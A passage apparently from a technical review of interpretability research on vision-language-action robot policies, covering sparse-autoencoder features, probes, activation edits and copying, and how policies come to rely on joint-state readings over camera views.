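| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these figures depend on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens at each moment into one vector before fitting their SAE, partly because storing the tokens from their DROID sample separately would have taken about 3.5 terabytes per layer. MIND encodes every token separately and finds many features whose names still fit in new episodes. This difference may arise because most tokens are image patches, and much of the image barely changes during an episode. Averaging the tokens could make the scene itself the easiest thing for an SAE to represent.

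Grant and colleagues averaged the activations at the 50 action tokens of π0.5, fitted an SAE to the averages and put its reconstructions back into the policy. The SAE captured more than 95% of the variance, but success across four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9% with the unmodified policy to 3.3%. They attribute the drop to averaging, which removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. A fairer test of averaging would compare this SAE with one that keeps the tokens separate, rather than with the unmodified policy.

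| Policy | Success with separate tokens | Success with averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

Averaging severely harmed two policies, did no harm to two others and helped X-VLA. The effect also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the policy. OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed when Grant and colleagues added the reconstruction to the original activation as a correction instead of replacing the activation with it. These results show that averaging can lose information a policy needs, but not that it makes general features look memorised, which Ahmed and colleagues' argument depends on.

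No study has changed only the averaging and recounted general features. MIND also uses more features per layer and a different definition of success. Swann and colleagues fit some SAEs to individual word tokens, while still averaging the patches of each camera image, and found fewer than ten general features per layer. That counts somewhat against the averaging explanation, although they had little data for this. Averaging also can't explain why DROID produced a larger share of general features than LIBERO, since the method was the same for both. The greater variety of DROID's scenes and tasks is a more likely reason.

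The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. MIND counts names that hold from new starting positions, while Swann and colleagues report the share of all features that are general. On OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features in a MIND dictionary (0.4%) had names that held, and Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% of OpenVLA's features as general. The match is partly a coincidence, because an unnamed feature may be general but represent a concept missing from the list. Still, MIND's results are compatible with most features being narrow.

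The classifier undercounts general features, as Swann and colleagues acknowledge. One feature switches on at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes, when the arm is in its home position, but the classifier labels it memorised because it switches on only once per episode. Another responds to grasping many kinds of lids in many scenes, but gets the same label because lids are rare in DROID. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future observations. It adds three more, but unless those correct the bias, its counts will share it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that general features are a minority, but not a figure as exact as 97%.

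### Features at state, depth and force positions

These SAE studies provide little evidence about the added sensors. Ahmed and colleagues come closest with LingBot-VLA, where they apply one SAE to the action expert's activations at its 50 action positions and its state position. On the pot-lifting task, they could name 9 or 10 state concepts using the SAE, depending on the random start, against 4 using single coordinates. The counts don't show how many of those names come from the state position. Swann and colleagues average any state tokens with 768 image tokens, so a feature specific to a joint reading would be hard to find.

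None of the four studies reports features for depth or force inputs. MIND's rule could be applied to these inputs without any words, for example by logging when wrist force exceeds 5 newtons and testing features against that log.

Whether an SAE suits such a position depends on the signal. SAEs are designed for quantities that are absent most of the time, such as a contact force that stays near zero until the hand touches something. Joint angles are different because every joint always has an angle. Because only a few features can be active at once, an SAE might split the elbow's range into pieces, with one feature for "nearly straight" and another for "sharply bent". Each feature could be named precisely even though none represented the elbow angle as a whole. Regression against the logged angle is the more natural tool for a continuous reading like this, while an SAE is more useful for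 finding events that nobody thought to log.

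## Does the policy act on what a label says it represents?

Regression and feature matching both label a direction with a quantity that varied with it in recordings. The direction may instead track something else that varied at the same time, and even a correctly labelled direction may not affect what the robot does next.

Bhardwaj and colleagues define three standards of evidence. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on ordinary held-out data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate after someone deliberately changes the inputs that determine the quantity. It is steerable if writing a new value into the activation makes the policy act as if the quantity had that value.

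### Breaking the usual correlation

A linear classifier applied to the features of MolmoBot's backbone can tell with 91.3% accuracy whether the gripper is touching the target. Always giving the more common answer would be right 65% of the time. The backbone can infer contact only from its images. But contact usually begins at about the same stage of an attempt, so the classifier might be detecting the stage instead.

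*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a contact classifier by making contact happen at the wrong time. With the arm held still, the simulator moved the object towards an open gripper in 1 cm steps until they touched, or pulled it out of the gripper's grasp until contact ended. The classifier had learned only from normal episodes, but it still detected contact well above chance. Forcing the gripper shut during the early touches did not lower detection, so the classifier was not just detecting a closed gripper. The reverse check, with the gripper forced open, had only 24 usable poses. These results are good evidence that the classifier's direction tracks contact, but not that the policy acts on it.

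The label for task phase was less well supported. A classifier on the action expert's activations sorts moments into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing with 92% accuracy, averaged over the four phases. MolmoBot normally receives two frames from each camera, eight steps apart, so it can detect motion. The researchers put the current frame in both slots, so the arm appeared to have stopped. During a reach, this shifted the decoded phase towards grasping and raised the share of steps commanding a closed gripper by 43 percentage points. During placing, that share fell by 68 points, so the gripper tended to open early. The share did not change during transport.

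The proposed explanation is that the arm stops in demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes, so the policy treats stillness as a sign that the next phase has begun. If so, the direction labelled "grasping" partly tracks whether the arm is moving, and a robot that paused for an unrelated reason might close its gripper when there is nothing to grasp. The repeated frame could affect the phase direction and the gripper command separately, so the experiment does not show that the direction causes the command. Testing that would require changing the direction while keeping the images the same.

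Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to repair their progress probe for π0.5, which ignored a swapped object name. They trained a new probe on examples with swapped instructions, labelled as showing no progress. The new probe responded to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data was 0.33, compared with 0.95 for the original. It also does not meet their definition of strong decodability, which requires a probe to handle the altered inputs without retraining.

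### Writing a new value into the activation

For a linear probe w·a + b, the smallest edit to the activation a that raises the prediction by Δ is

a′ = a + (Δ/‖w‖²) w.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used this edit at the start of π0.5's backbone to make the robot appear 20% further through its task. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the actions did not come to resemble those from later in the demonstration. The researchers conclude that progress is not steerable.

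The experiment shows that this particular direction gives no useful control over the robot, but the policy may track progress along other directions. The flat readings at later layers are also weak evidence that the network discarded the edit. Each layer adds to the activation, so the edit stays in it unless something cancels it. But the surviving edit changes the reading of a later probe with weights v by only Δ(v·w)/‖w‖², which is close to zero if v and w are nearly at right angles.

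Editing the wrist angle encoded in MolmoBot's activations changed its behaviour, but in an unexpected direction. Activations in the action expert follow an arc as the angle changes, so no single vector shifts the encoded angle by the same amount from every starting point. The researchers therefore trained a small network to map activations onto a circle and back. To add 20° to the encoded angle, software rotates the point on the circle by 20°, converts the old and new points back into activations, and adds the difference between them to the original activation.

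Across 28 edits in seven scenes, the wrist turned the opposite way from the written angle, by 0.33 ± 0.08 degrees for each degree written. Writing +20° therefore turned it back by about 6.6°. If the edited direction held a command, the wrist would have turned by about the written angle.

A thermostat that reads two degrees too high behaves the same way, letting the room cool. The paper calls this kind of direction a belief, meaning that it holds the policy's estimate of the current state. The policy acts to close the gap between that estimate and its goal. If the true angle is θ, the goal is θ* and the edit adds e to the estimate, the gap closes when θ + e = θ*, which puts the wrist at θ* − e. Holding the edit in place should therefore turn the wrist backwards by e. In six scenes, it turned backwards by 1.0 to 1.3 times e. The close match in size supports this explanation better than the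 reversed direction alone would, but the explanation doesn't account for the overshoot.

An action direction, by contrast, holds the command itself. To find one for the gripper, the researchers worked backwards from the policy's output. For each moment they searched for an edit δ that minimised

(gripper error)² + (arm movement)² + (jerkiness)² + ‖δ‖²,

with a weight on each term. The first term flips the gripper command, the next two keep the arm still and its motion smooth, and the last keeps the edit small. In a late layer of the action expert, one direction accounted for about 70% of the variation among 1,666 such edits. Moving along it was enough to flip the command, but it also disturbed the arm joints, and preventing that took several more directions.

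The search optimises these edits to flip the gripper, so its failures are more informative than its successes. In MolmoBot's backbone, a probe can predict the gripper command with an R² of 0.86 by layer 20, and the command stays readable in later layers. But by layer 28, even optimised edits flipped the gripper no more often than a control edit did. Each layer of the action expert reads the backbone layer at the same depth, so a change that late can reach only the expert's last few layers. This result comes from only 29 edits per layer, and the researchers read the gripper commands from the output without running them on the robot.

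The wrist and gripper experiments differ in method as well as in the quantity they edit. The wrist edit was derived from the structure of the activations and the gripper edit from the output, and a wrist edit derived from the output might well turn the wrist as commanded. "Belief" and "action" therefore describe particular directions better than they describe whole quantities. The difference between belief and action might also explain why some π0.5 features moved the arm contrary to their names when MIND clamped them, since a name chosen from recordings does not distinguish an estimate from a command.

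### Copying activations from another task

A more drastic test needs no label at all. Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5 they replaced the activations at all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at every step. They then asked whether the robot's actions a looked more like those from the old task, a_old, or those it would normally take in the new one, a_new:

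Δ = cos(a, a_old) − cos(a, a_new).

Cosines of 0.70 and 0.30 give a Δ of 0.40, which counts as following the old task. The main override rate excludes near ties, where the cosines differ by 0.05 or less, such as 0.52 and 0.50. By this measure, π0.5 followed the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and SmolVLA in 52.1% of 720.

| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Comparison used with ties |
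|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | action direction |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | action direction |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | hand velocity |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | hand velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | one verdict per episode |

The ranking of the models depends heavily on the measure. SmolVLA's 52.1% also combines copies into its action expert, which had an override rate of 78.6%, with copies into its backbone, which had a rate of 25.6%. For technical reasons, Grant and colleagues replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA. The gap between 99.6% and 52.1% therefore overstates how differently the two models' action experts respond.

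The override rate can also be high when the robot does not closely copy the old movement. In a smaller π0.5 experiment, all 35 episodes with full replacement counted for the old task, although their average cosine with it was only 0.55. In another, Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the copied steps and 87% of episodes still counted, so the measure seems to reflect mainly the general direction of travel. The whole hand path was closer to that of the old task in 87% of 338 episodes. The content of the activations does matter, since random vectors of the same length gave an override rate of 45.5%, which is about chance.

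The bigger problem is where the copying takes place. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18 layers, so once software has replaced them, nothing in the new scene can affect the output. The copied activations supply all the changes that turn the random starting noise ε into an action, so the result is

a = a_old + (ε_new − ε_old).

Grant and colleagues confirmed that with the same starting noise, the output is exactly the old action. This choice of layers almost guarantees the 99.6% figure, so the figure can't show that π0.5 ignores the scene in normal use.

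They repeated the test on a real arm, a UR10e running π0.5, this time reusing the old noise. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. With the stacking activations copied in, the robot stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, even though it was told to move the toy. With the toy activations copied in and an instruction to stack, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without copying, it never did the task it hadn't been told to do.

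Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with copied activations, the robot went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty space or whatever was there. When they swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without copied activations, the same policy reached the moved object.

These trials show that the copied activations specify a movement to a place rather than to an object, but not that the policy stores the place in absolute workspace coordinates. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that coordinates relative to the scene would also fit the results, and that they did not shift the whole simulated world to distinguish the two. The policy may not store a location at all. In the simulated tests, π0.5's actions are changes in hand position, so replaying them from the same starting pose would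 bring the hand to the same place anyway. Starting the arm from a different pose would test this.

Moving objects without editing the activations gives better evidence that a policy relies on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, where moving them cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. Their own real arm still worked when an object was moved, so the reliance seems to vary with the training and the setting.

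Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Because the edit was early in the backbone, the action expert still had to plan the movement from the scene, so this is more convincing evidence that the policy uses the direction than a later edit would give. However, the edit only supplied a missing goal, and they did not test it against a competing instruction.

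### When the policy encodes an instruction but follows the scene

Each LIBERO-Object scene has only one target object in training, so a policy can infer the task from the image alone. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

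| Setting | Model | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

A linear probe on the instruction tokens of the two VLAs nonetheless identified the newly named object almost perfectly, and it did as well before fine-tuning. Like reading a joint angle back from a state token, this shows only that the network preserves its input, not that it has located the object in the image.

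Jiang and colleagues also applied each policy's output layer to intermediate activations, to see what action the policy would produce at that point. Naming a different object in the instruction changed these actions in all four models, so the instruction affects the computation. But they measured only the size of the change, not whether it pointed towards the new object, and they used one episode per model.

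π0.5 evidently depends more on the instruction when the image doesn't make the task clear. On LIBERO-Object, replacing the instruction's nouns with random ones barely lowered its success rate on the original task (98.2% to 96.6%), while replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered it to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share a scene, random nouns lowered it from 98.0% to 81.5%, and a random sentence lowered it to 11.7%.

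*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes a related point about π0.5, that a policy can succeed without language even when changing the language alters its internal computation. The study also found that a quick estimate of an activation's effect can be small even when directly replacing the activation has a larger effect.

It is still unclear why the encoded name has so little control over the policy's actions. Fine-tuning made π0.5's instruction activations vary more with the scene and less with the named object. This is consistent with the policy's behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it is the cause.

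### What each test allows an analyst to claim

| Test | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on held-out episodes | accurate predictions | The activation contains information that varies with the quantity. |
| Breaking the correlation | the reading still follows the quantity | The direction tracks this quantity and not the rival that the test separated from it. |
| Editing one direction | behaviour changes consistently, and more than with random edits | The policy acts on this direction. |
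| Copying whole activations | the old behaviour returns | These activations are enough to produce the behaviour, for reasons that the test does not identify. |
| Changing only the input | behaviour changes to match | The policy follows this input in this situation. |

When editing a feature changes behaviour, the direction of the change helps refine the feature's label. Movement opposite to the edit, as with the wrist, suggests that the feature estimates the current state, while movement in the same direction suggests a command. The wrist-angle label is among the best supported so far, because the feature's reading followed the raw joint number when the images stayed the same, and editing it moved the wrist by a predictable amount.

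An edit that doesn't change the robot's behaviour supports a much weaker claim than one that does. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues replaced the 20 of 1,024 coordinates that best distinguished one goal from another with values from another task. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its own task every time. Replacing the 15 coordinates most closely tied to movement had just as little effect. Both edits may have been too small to matter, so the result doesn't show that the policy chooses a goal without using the 20 coordinates.

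## When does a policy follow its joint state instead of its cameras?

π0.5 often goes for the object that training made familiar, even when the instruction names another one. A policy can neglect its cameras in a similar way. If joint readings alone predict most of what a demonstrator did next, imitation gives the network little pressure to learn the same thing from pixels. The resulting policy works while the scene resembles the demonstrations, but it can fail when the table, the object or the robot's starting pose moves.

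### How imitation comes to favour the state

A robot arm moves only slightly between commands. At 50 commands a second, a hand travelling at 20 cm per second moves 4 mm per step. If actions are target positions, a policy that outputs the hand's current position is only about 4 mm off for the next step. Copying is less accurate for the last actions in a one-second chunk, but the state still predicts the motion if every demonstration follows much the same path. For example, when the hand is low, it is usually about to grasp if the gripper is open and about to lift if the gripper is closed.

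A simplified example shows when a policy would have no use for the camera. Suppose it needs to know the gap between the hand's height z and the table. The joint readings give z exactly, while the camera gives the gap with a typical error of σ. If the table heights in the demonstrations have an average of h̄ and a standard deviation of τ, the most accurate weighted average of the two sources is

gap = w × (camera estimate) + (1 − w)(z − h̄), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

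If every demonstration uses an 80 cm table, τ is zero and so is the camera's weight w, however accurate the camera is. At a 90 cm table, the policy would overestimate the gap by 10 cm and drive the gripper into the surface. More demonstrations at 80 cm would not help. If the heights had varied by 1 cm and the camera's error were 0.5 cm, w would be 0.8 and the policy would overestimate the gap by only 2 cm.

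This problem is older than VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, because it may mistake something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the paper's driving example, in which a camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these images learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking well, but when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes.

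Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified a common form of causal confusion called the copycat problem, in which a policy that receives several past observations can infer its previous action and repeat it. At a red traffic light, a driver brakes for many steps and then accelerates, so a policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except when the light changes, but a car driven this way would never set off.

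Wen and colleagues proposed that policies learn to copy their previous action when successive actions are strongly correlated and the observations reveal the previous action. To detect copying, they trained policies on pairs of observations in six simulated control tasks, then fitted a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For a hopping robot, the prediction error for the policy's actions was about an eighth of the error for the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

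A robot's joint readings can reveal its previous action even without a history, because the arm has just moved towards its last target. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers instead attribute such failures to covariate shift, in which a policy's small errors take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. The two explanations overlap, since a shortcut does little harm until the situation differs from the demonstrations.

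### Measuring reliance on the state

A policy trained without joint state may learn to locate the arm in the images instead, so its performance doesn't show how much a policy trained with joint state relies on it.

Removing the state from a trained policy tests that policy directly, but setting the normalised readings to zero can give the policy a false reading instead of no reading. Jung and Park (2026) faced a similar problem when they masked wrist-camera images in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*. Because a masked input may be unlike anything in training, they interpret the result as the policy's sensitivity to the input, not as how much the input contributes to causing the behaviour.

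Attention weights are easy to record but can overstate or understate a token's influence. A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a vector, so a state token with 1% of the attention can contribute more than an image patch with 5% if its vector is long enough. Recording only the attention to the state token also misses indirect effects, such as the shift in attention among image patches that Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured.

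A fourth method is to shift the state's value and see whether the action changes accordingly. Changing only the state in software makes it contradict the images in a way that never occurred in training. The test then shows which input the policy follows when the two conflict, but the policy may combine them differently when they agree. Physically moving the arm avoids the contradiction but also changes the images, so the analyst can't tell which input caused the new behaviour.

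### Failures that the state can cause

Zhao, Lu and colleagues recorded every demonstration of putting a pen in a holder with the table at 80 cm. At 72 cm and 90 cm, their π0 policy failed all 60 attempts, but it succeeded in all 60 when they corrected the state by hand for the change in table height. The cameras were therefore good enough for the task, and the policy failed because the height reading had shifted from its value in the demonstrations.

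They then trained policies without any state. Average success across their real-robot tasks rose from 0% to 85% under height changes and from 6% to 64% under horizontal changes, but barely changed in familiar positions. On the pen task, removing the state also helped two other kinds of policy, ACT and Diffusion Policy, so the problem isn't specific to VLAs.

These gains depended on the action format. The policies output relative hand movements. A movement such as "2 cm down" is correct at any table height if the hand is in the same position relative to the table. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also tried absolute hand poses, absolute joint angles and relative joint angles. Without state input, policies using these formats always succeeded in familiar positions and never in new ones. Relative joint angles fail because the same joint rotation moves the hand differently depending on the arm's pose.

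The state-free policy's success also depended on camera coverage. The main pick-and-place tests used an overhead camera and two wide-angle wrist cameras, one above the gripper and one below. With the overhead camera alone, the policy's success on the pen task fell from 98% to 22% at new heights and from 58% to 13% at new horizontal positions. But wide-angle views aren't always necessary. With ordinary wrist cameras, removing the state still raised success under horizontal changes from 18% to 83% for folding a shirt and from 12% to 78% for fetching a bottle from a refrigerator.

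A starting pose can also determine which arm a robot uses. Jung and Park trained GR00T N1.5 to pick up an apple with a simulated two-armed humanoid. Their first demonstrations used one starting pose for apples on the left and another for apples on the right, so the policy could choose a hand from the pose alone. They later collected demonstrations from eight poses, each with apples on both sides. Even then, from one starting pose absent from the training data, the policy reached with its right hand for an apple on the left in 7 of 8 attempts.

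Jung and Park traced this error to two joints of the right arm. When they replaced those two angles with values from another pose, the robot made the error in none of 4 attempts. The reverse swap in the other pose raised the error from 0 of 12 attempts to 7 of 7, and swapping two other joints made almost no difference. The samples are small, but the swap worked in both directions. The swap doesn't isolate the state, because moving the arm also changed the camera images. Masking the right wrist camera cut the wrong-hand rate from 97% to 41%, so part of the cue was visual.

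Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what their paper *ReViP* calls false completion, in which a robot carries on as if a failed step had succeeded. They made a real robot running π0 close its gripper too early, so it failed to grasp a cup. The robot continued to the goal empty-handed in 46 of 50 trials. When they set the state input to zero, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But zeroing the input also lowered success in ordinary runs from 70% to 40%.

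Li and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too much on its state and too little on vision. The experiment shows that the state affected whether the policy continued, but it is weaker evidence that removing the state made the policy use its cameras more. A zero may have represented a half-open gripper, and that false reading could itself have prompted another grasp. Sending the reading for a fully open gripper, while keeping every other joint reading correct, would help distinguish the two explanations.

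### How the state can slow visual learning

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, trace the imbalance to the way the two inputs compete during training. Suppose one branch of a network computes s from the state, another computes v from the images, and the predicted action is s + v. For a demonstrated action a, the training loss is

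(a − s − v)².

Both branches learn from the same remaining error, a − s − v. When a gripper closes, its reading changes clearly, while the image may change by only a few pixels. The state branch therefore learns faster, and once it has removed most of the error, little is left to train the vision branch.

Lu and colleagues found that vision-only policies succeeded 72.6% of the time on average across eight simulated tasks, against 62.8% for policies that also received the state. To find when the state lowered success, they ran the vision-only policy on an assembly task and let the policy with state take over for ten steps at a time. This made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it lowered success when the robot had to locate the next part. That fits their explanation, since the state contains no information about where an object is.

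The set-up made a shortcut especially easy to learn. The gripper always started in the same position while the objects moved, so its position was a good guide to the stage of the task. The policies also received five observations at a time, enough to reveal the robot's recent motion. The size of the effect may therefore differ for robots that start from varied poses and receive only the current state.

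### What a policy loses without its state

In the matched comparison by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, including the current state raised average success by only one to three percentage points. *Let It Be Simple* gives a much stronger case for keeping state, because its small policy's performance collapsed without it. However, two other studies of the same LIBERO suites found that π0 performed about the same without state.

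| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with state, Zhao, Lu and colleagues | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 87.6% | 93.8% |
| π0 trained without state | 97.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| π0 with state, Li and colleagues | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π0 with state set to zero | 94.8% | 95.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 90.5% |
| Small policy with state, *Let It Be Simple* | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
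| Small policy without state | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% |

The small policy without state could still match recorded hand movements because a recording keeps the arm on the demonstrator's path. Let e be the arm's distance from that path. Suppose each step adds a small error ε, and the policy corrects a fraction k of the distance that has already built up:

next e = (1 − k)e + ε.

On recorded data the distance e is always zero, so two policies with the same ε get the same score even if their k differs, but they behave very differently when they control the robot. If ε is 0.5 mm and k is 0.1, e levels off at 5 mm. If k is zero, e reaches 50 mm after 100 steps. An exact reading of the arm's position could raise k by revealing deviations that are hard to judge from an image.

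A restart experiment on LIBERO-Object shows that drift is only part of the explanation. Each policy continued from simulation snapshots saved shortly before the grasp and at the grasp.

| Policy that continues | From failed runs without state | From successful runs with state |
|---|---|---|
| With state, before the grasp | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| With state, at the grasp | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Without state, before the grasp | 5.6% | 38.9% |
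| Without state, at the grasp | 5.6% | 50.0% |

The policy with state rescued almost all of the failing runs, so the arm had not drifted too far to recover. The policy without state was also bad at finishing the task, even from good positions. The paper tentatively suggests that state helps more because the right action is easy to learn from it than because it adds information.

That could explain why π0 performed so much better without state. The small policy has about 109 million active parameters and uses four layers of its vision encoder, while π0's backbone alone has more than two billion parameters. The larger network may locate the arm accurately from the images. Retraining probably doesn't explain the gap, because the small policy's accuracy on recordings suggests that it too was trained without state. The paper also trains a larger policy with the complete vision encoder, and removing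 state from that policy would test whether a larger network needs it less.

The state can also reveal a failure that the cameras miss. *ACiT* (2026) presents a policy that relies mainly on joint readings and uses vision to adjust them. When the policy misses a cube, the gripper closes further than it would around an object, the arm doesn't take the expected load, and the cube is still visible on the table. In one real-robot trial, the policy backed off and tried again. The other policies kept searching in the same place in the runs the researchers inspected, but the paper gives no count.

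This seems to contradict the false completions that Li and colleagues found, where a policy with state input carried on after an empty grasp. The training data may explain the difference. *ACiT*'s demonstrations included backing off and retrying, so the policy could learn what to do when the gripper closed on nothing. Li and colleagues recorded only successful demonstrations on their real robot, in which the robot normally moved to the goal after closing its gripper.

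### Which differences between the studies matter

How much the training and test scenes vary seems to matter most. LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its demonstrations, so the link a policy learns between arm position and action usually still holds. Zhao, Lu and colleagues broke that link by training at one table height and testing at others. A policy that relies on this link can therefore score well on LIBERO but fail at a new table height.

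Action format determines whether removing the state can help. A policy that outputs relative hand movements can choose the right action from a wrist image without knowing the arm's absolute position, but one that outputs absolute targets needs that position, because a wrist image may look the same at every table height. Action format can't explain the disagreement on LIBERO, though, because LIBERO's actions are relative hand movements. Camera coverage can't explain it either, because Zhao, Lu and colleagues describe LIBERO's camera views as severely limited and still found that removing the state did not hurt performance.

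The coordinate frame offers a middle course between keeping a reading and removing it. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, trained an ACT policy to pick up fallen bottles from the back of shop shelves. Their robot moves on two rails, so the rail readings at the start depend on which bottle it is facing. They tried subtracting the starting reading s₀ from every later reading sₜ:

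s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀.

A rail that moves from 1.20 m to 1.25 m then gives a reading of 0.05 m, the same as one that moves from 0.60 m to 0.65 m. The policy still receives the distance the robot has moved, but the reading no longer depends on where the robot started.

| Rail readings | Rail actions | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | absolute | 5% | 0% |
| None | relative to the current position | 20% | 20% |
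| Relative to the start of the episode | relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |

Removing the rail readings worked better than using absolute ones, but readings relative to the start worked best. The policy with absolute readings scored zero at new positions partly because Alvarez and colleagues stopped that test when the robot moved dangerously. The comparison also changes the actions along with the readings, so it can't show how much each contributed. All three policies kept absolute readings for the arm and gripper, so the result applies only to the two rails. It suggests that designers should consider, for each reading, whether its absolute value will mean the same thing where the robot is used.

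### Remedies and their measured effects

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* notes that fixes for causal confusion have so far been specific to each case, except for the laborious one of repeatedly asking an expert what to do. The remedies below were tested on different tasks, so their scores can be compared only within the same test.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
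| Remove the state | pen task, new table heights | 0% | 98% |
| Add random noise to the height reading | pen task, new table heights | 0% | 63% |
| Record demonstrations at ten table heights | pen task, new table heights | 0% | 12% |
| Use eight starting poses instead of two | apple task, one camera | 5.8% | 63.3% |
| Add two starting poses near a weak one | apple task, the weak pose | 30% | 75% |
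| Hide the state at random during training | eight simulated tasks | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Slow the learning of the state branch (GAP) | eight simulated tasks | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Add descriptions of visible progress (ReViP) | eight altered LIBERO tasks | 36% | 59% |

Removing the state is the simplest fix, but it has drawbacks even when the action format and cameras suit a state-free policy. Zhao, Lu and colleagues warn that such a policy may need more fine-tuning when the background changes, and that an idle second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly.

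Adding noise of up to 5 cm to the height reading also worked much better than recording at heights from 75 to 84 cm. Both spread the readings by about the same amount, so going by the weighted-average example, they should have helped about equally. The difference may be because noise makes the reading unreliable within each scene, while with real height changes every reading stays correct and the network can memorise a path for each height. The test also put the extra recordings at a disadvantage, because both test heights, 72 cm and 90 cm, were outside the recorded range.

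Jung and Park had more success with varied data. Their eight-pose dataset was no larger than the original (304 episodes against 306), so the gain came from its composition. Because each pose appeared with apples on both sides, the pose no longer predicted the correct hand.

GAP, the method from Lu and colleagues, keeps the state but limits how fast the network learns from it. Software splits each demonstration into stretches of steady motion, and a small network estimates how likely each moment is to fall at a transition between them. During the first half of training, GAP shrinks the updates to the state branch, most strongly where a transition is likely. Policies trained this way beat the vision-only ones by about eight points on average, so the state was useful once it no longer interfered with visual learning. Across four tasks, Octo, a pretrained robot policy, averaged 83% with vision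 alone, 73% with state added and 90% with state and GAP.

Lu and colleagues checked the vision branch by freezing it and training a new output network on its features alone. On the assembly task, this succeeded 61% of the time without GAP and 74% with it. But the gain may depend less on timing than they suggest. Their published algorithm averages the transition estimates over each batch of training examples, which would even out most of the difference between phases. Slowing the state branch's learning by a constant amount might achieve much of the same effect.

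Wen and colleagues instead remove the misleading information. They train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. Successive actions are often nearly the same, so removing everything about the previous one would make the next one hard to predict. The second network therefore also receives the next action, so that the policy is not trained to discard information the two actions share.

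ReViP adds visual information and keeps the joint state as an input. Once per action chunk, a separate vision-language model uses the view of the scene to describe the stage of the task, for example that the robot is no longer holding the cheese. A vector derived from this description scales and shifts the features π0 computes from its images and instruction. A much larger vision-language model raised success only from 59% to 62%. ReViP increases the time per policy call from 45 to 62 milliseconds.

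These gains don't show that the state caused the original failures, since a second vision model could help any policy that overlooks something in the scene. Two of the eight test tasks swap the butter and the cream cheese, and π0 succeeded on only 6% and 24% of attempts at them. A policy without any state input could also fail those tasks by going to the place where the named object used to be.

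## What does each camera view contribute?

Most VLAs receive a scene view and at least one wrist view. Both often show the object that the robot has to pick up, but policies use the two views very differently. In simulation, researchers can make objects invisible to one camera while leaving them on the table. When the objects are invisible to the wrist camera, π0.5 nearly always fails.

### How several views become one sequence

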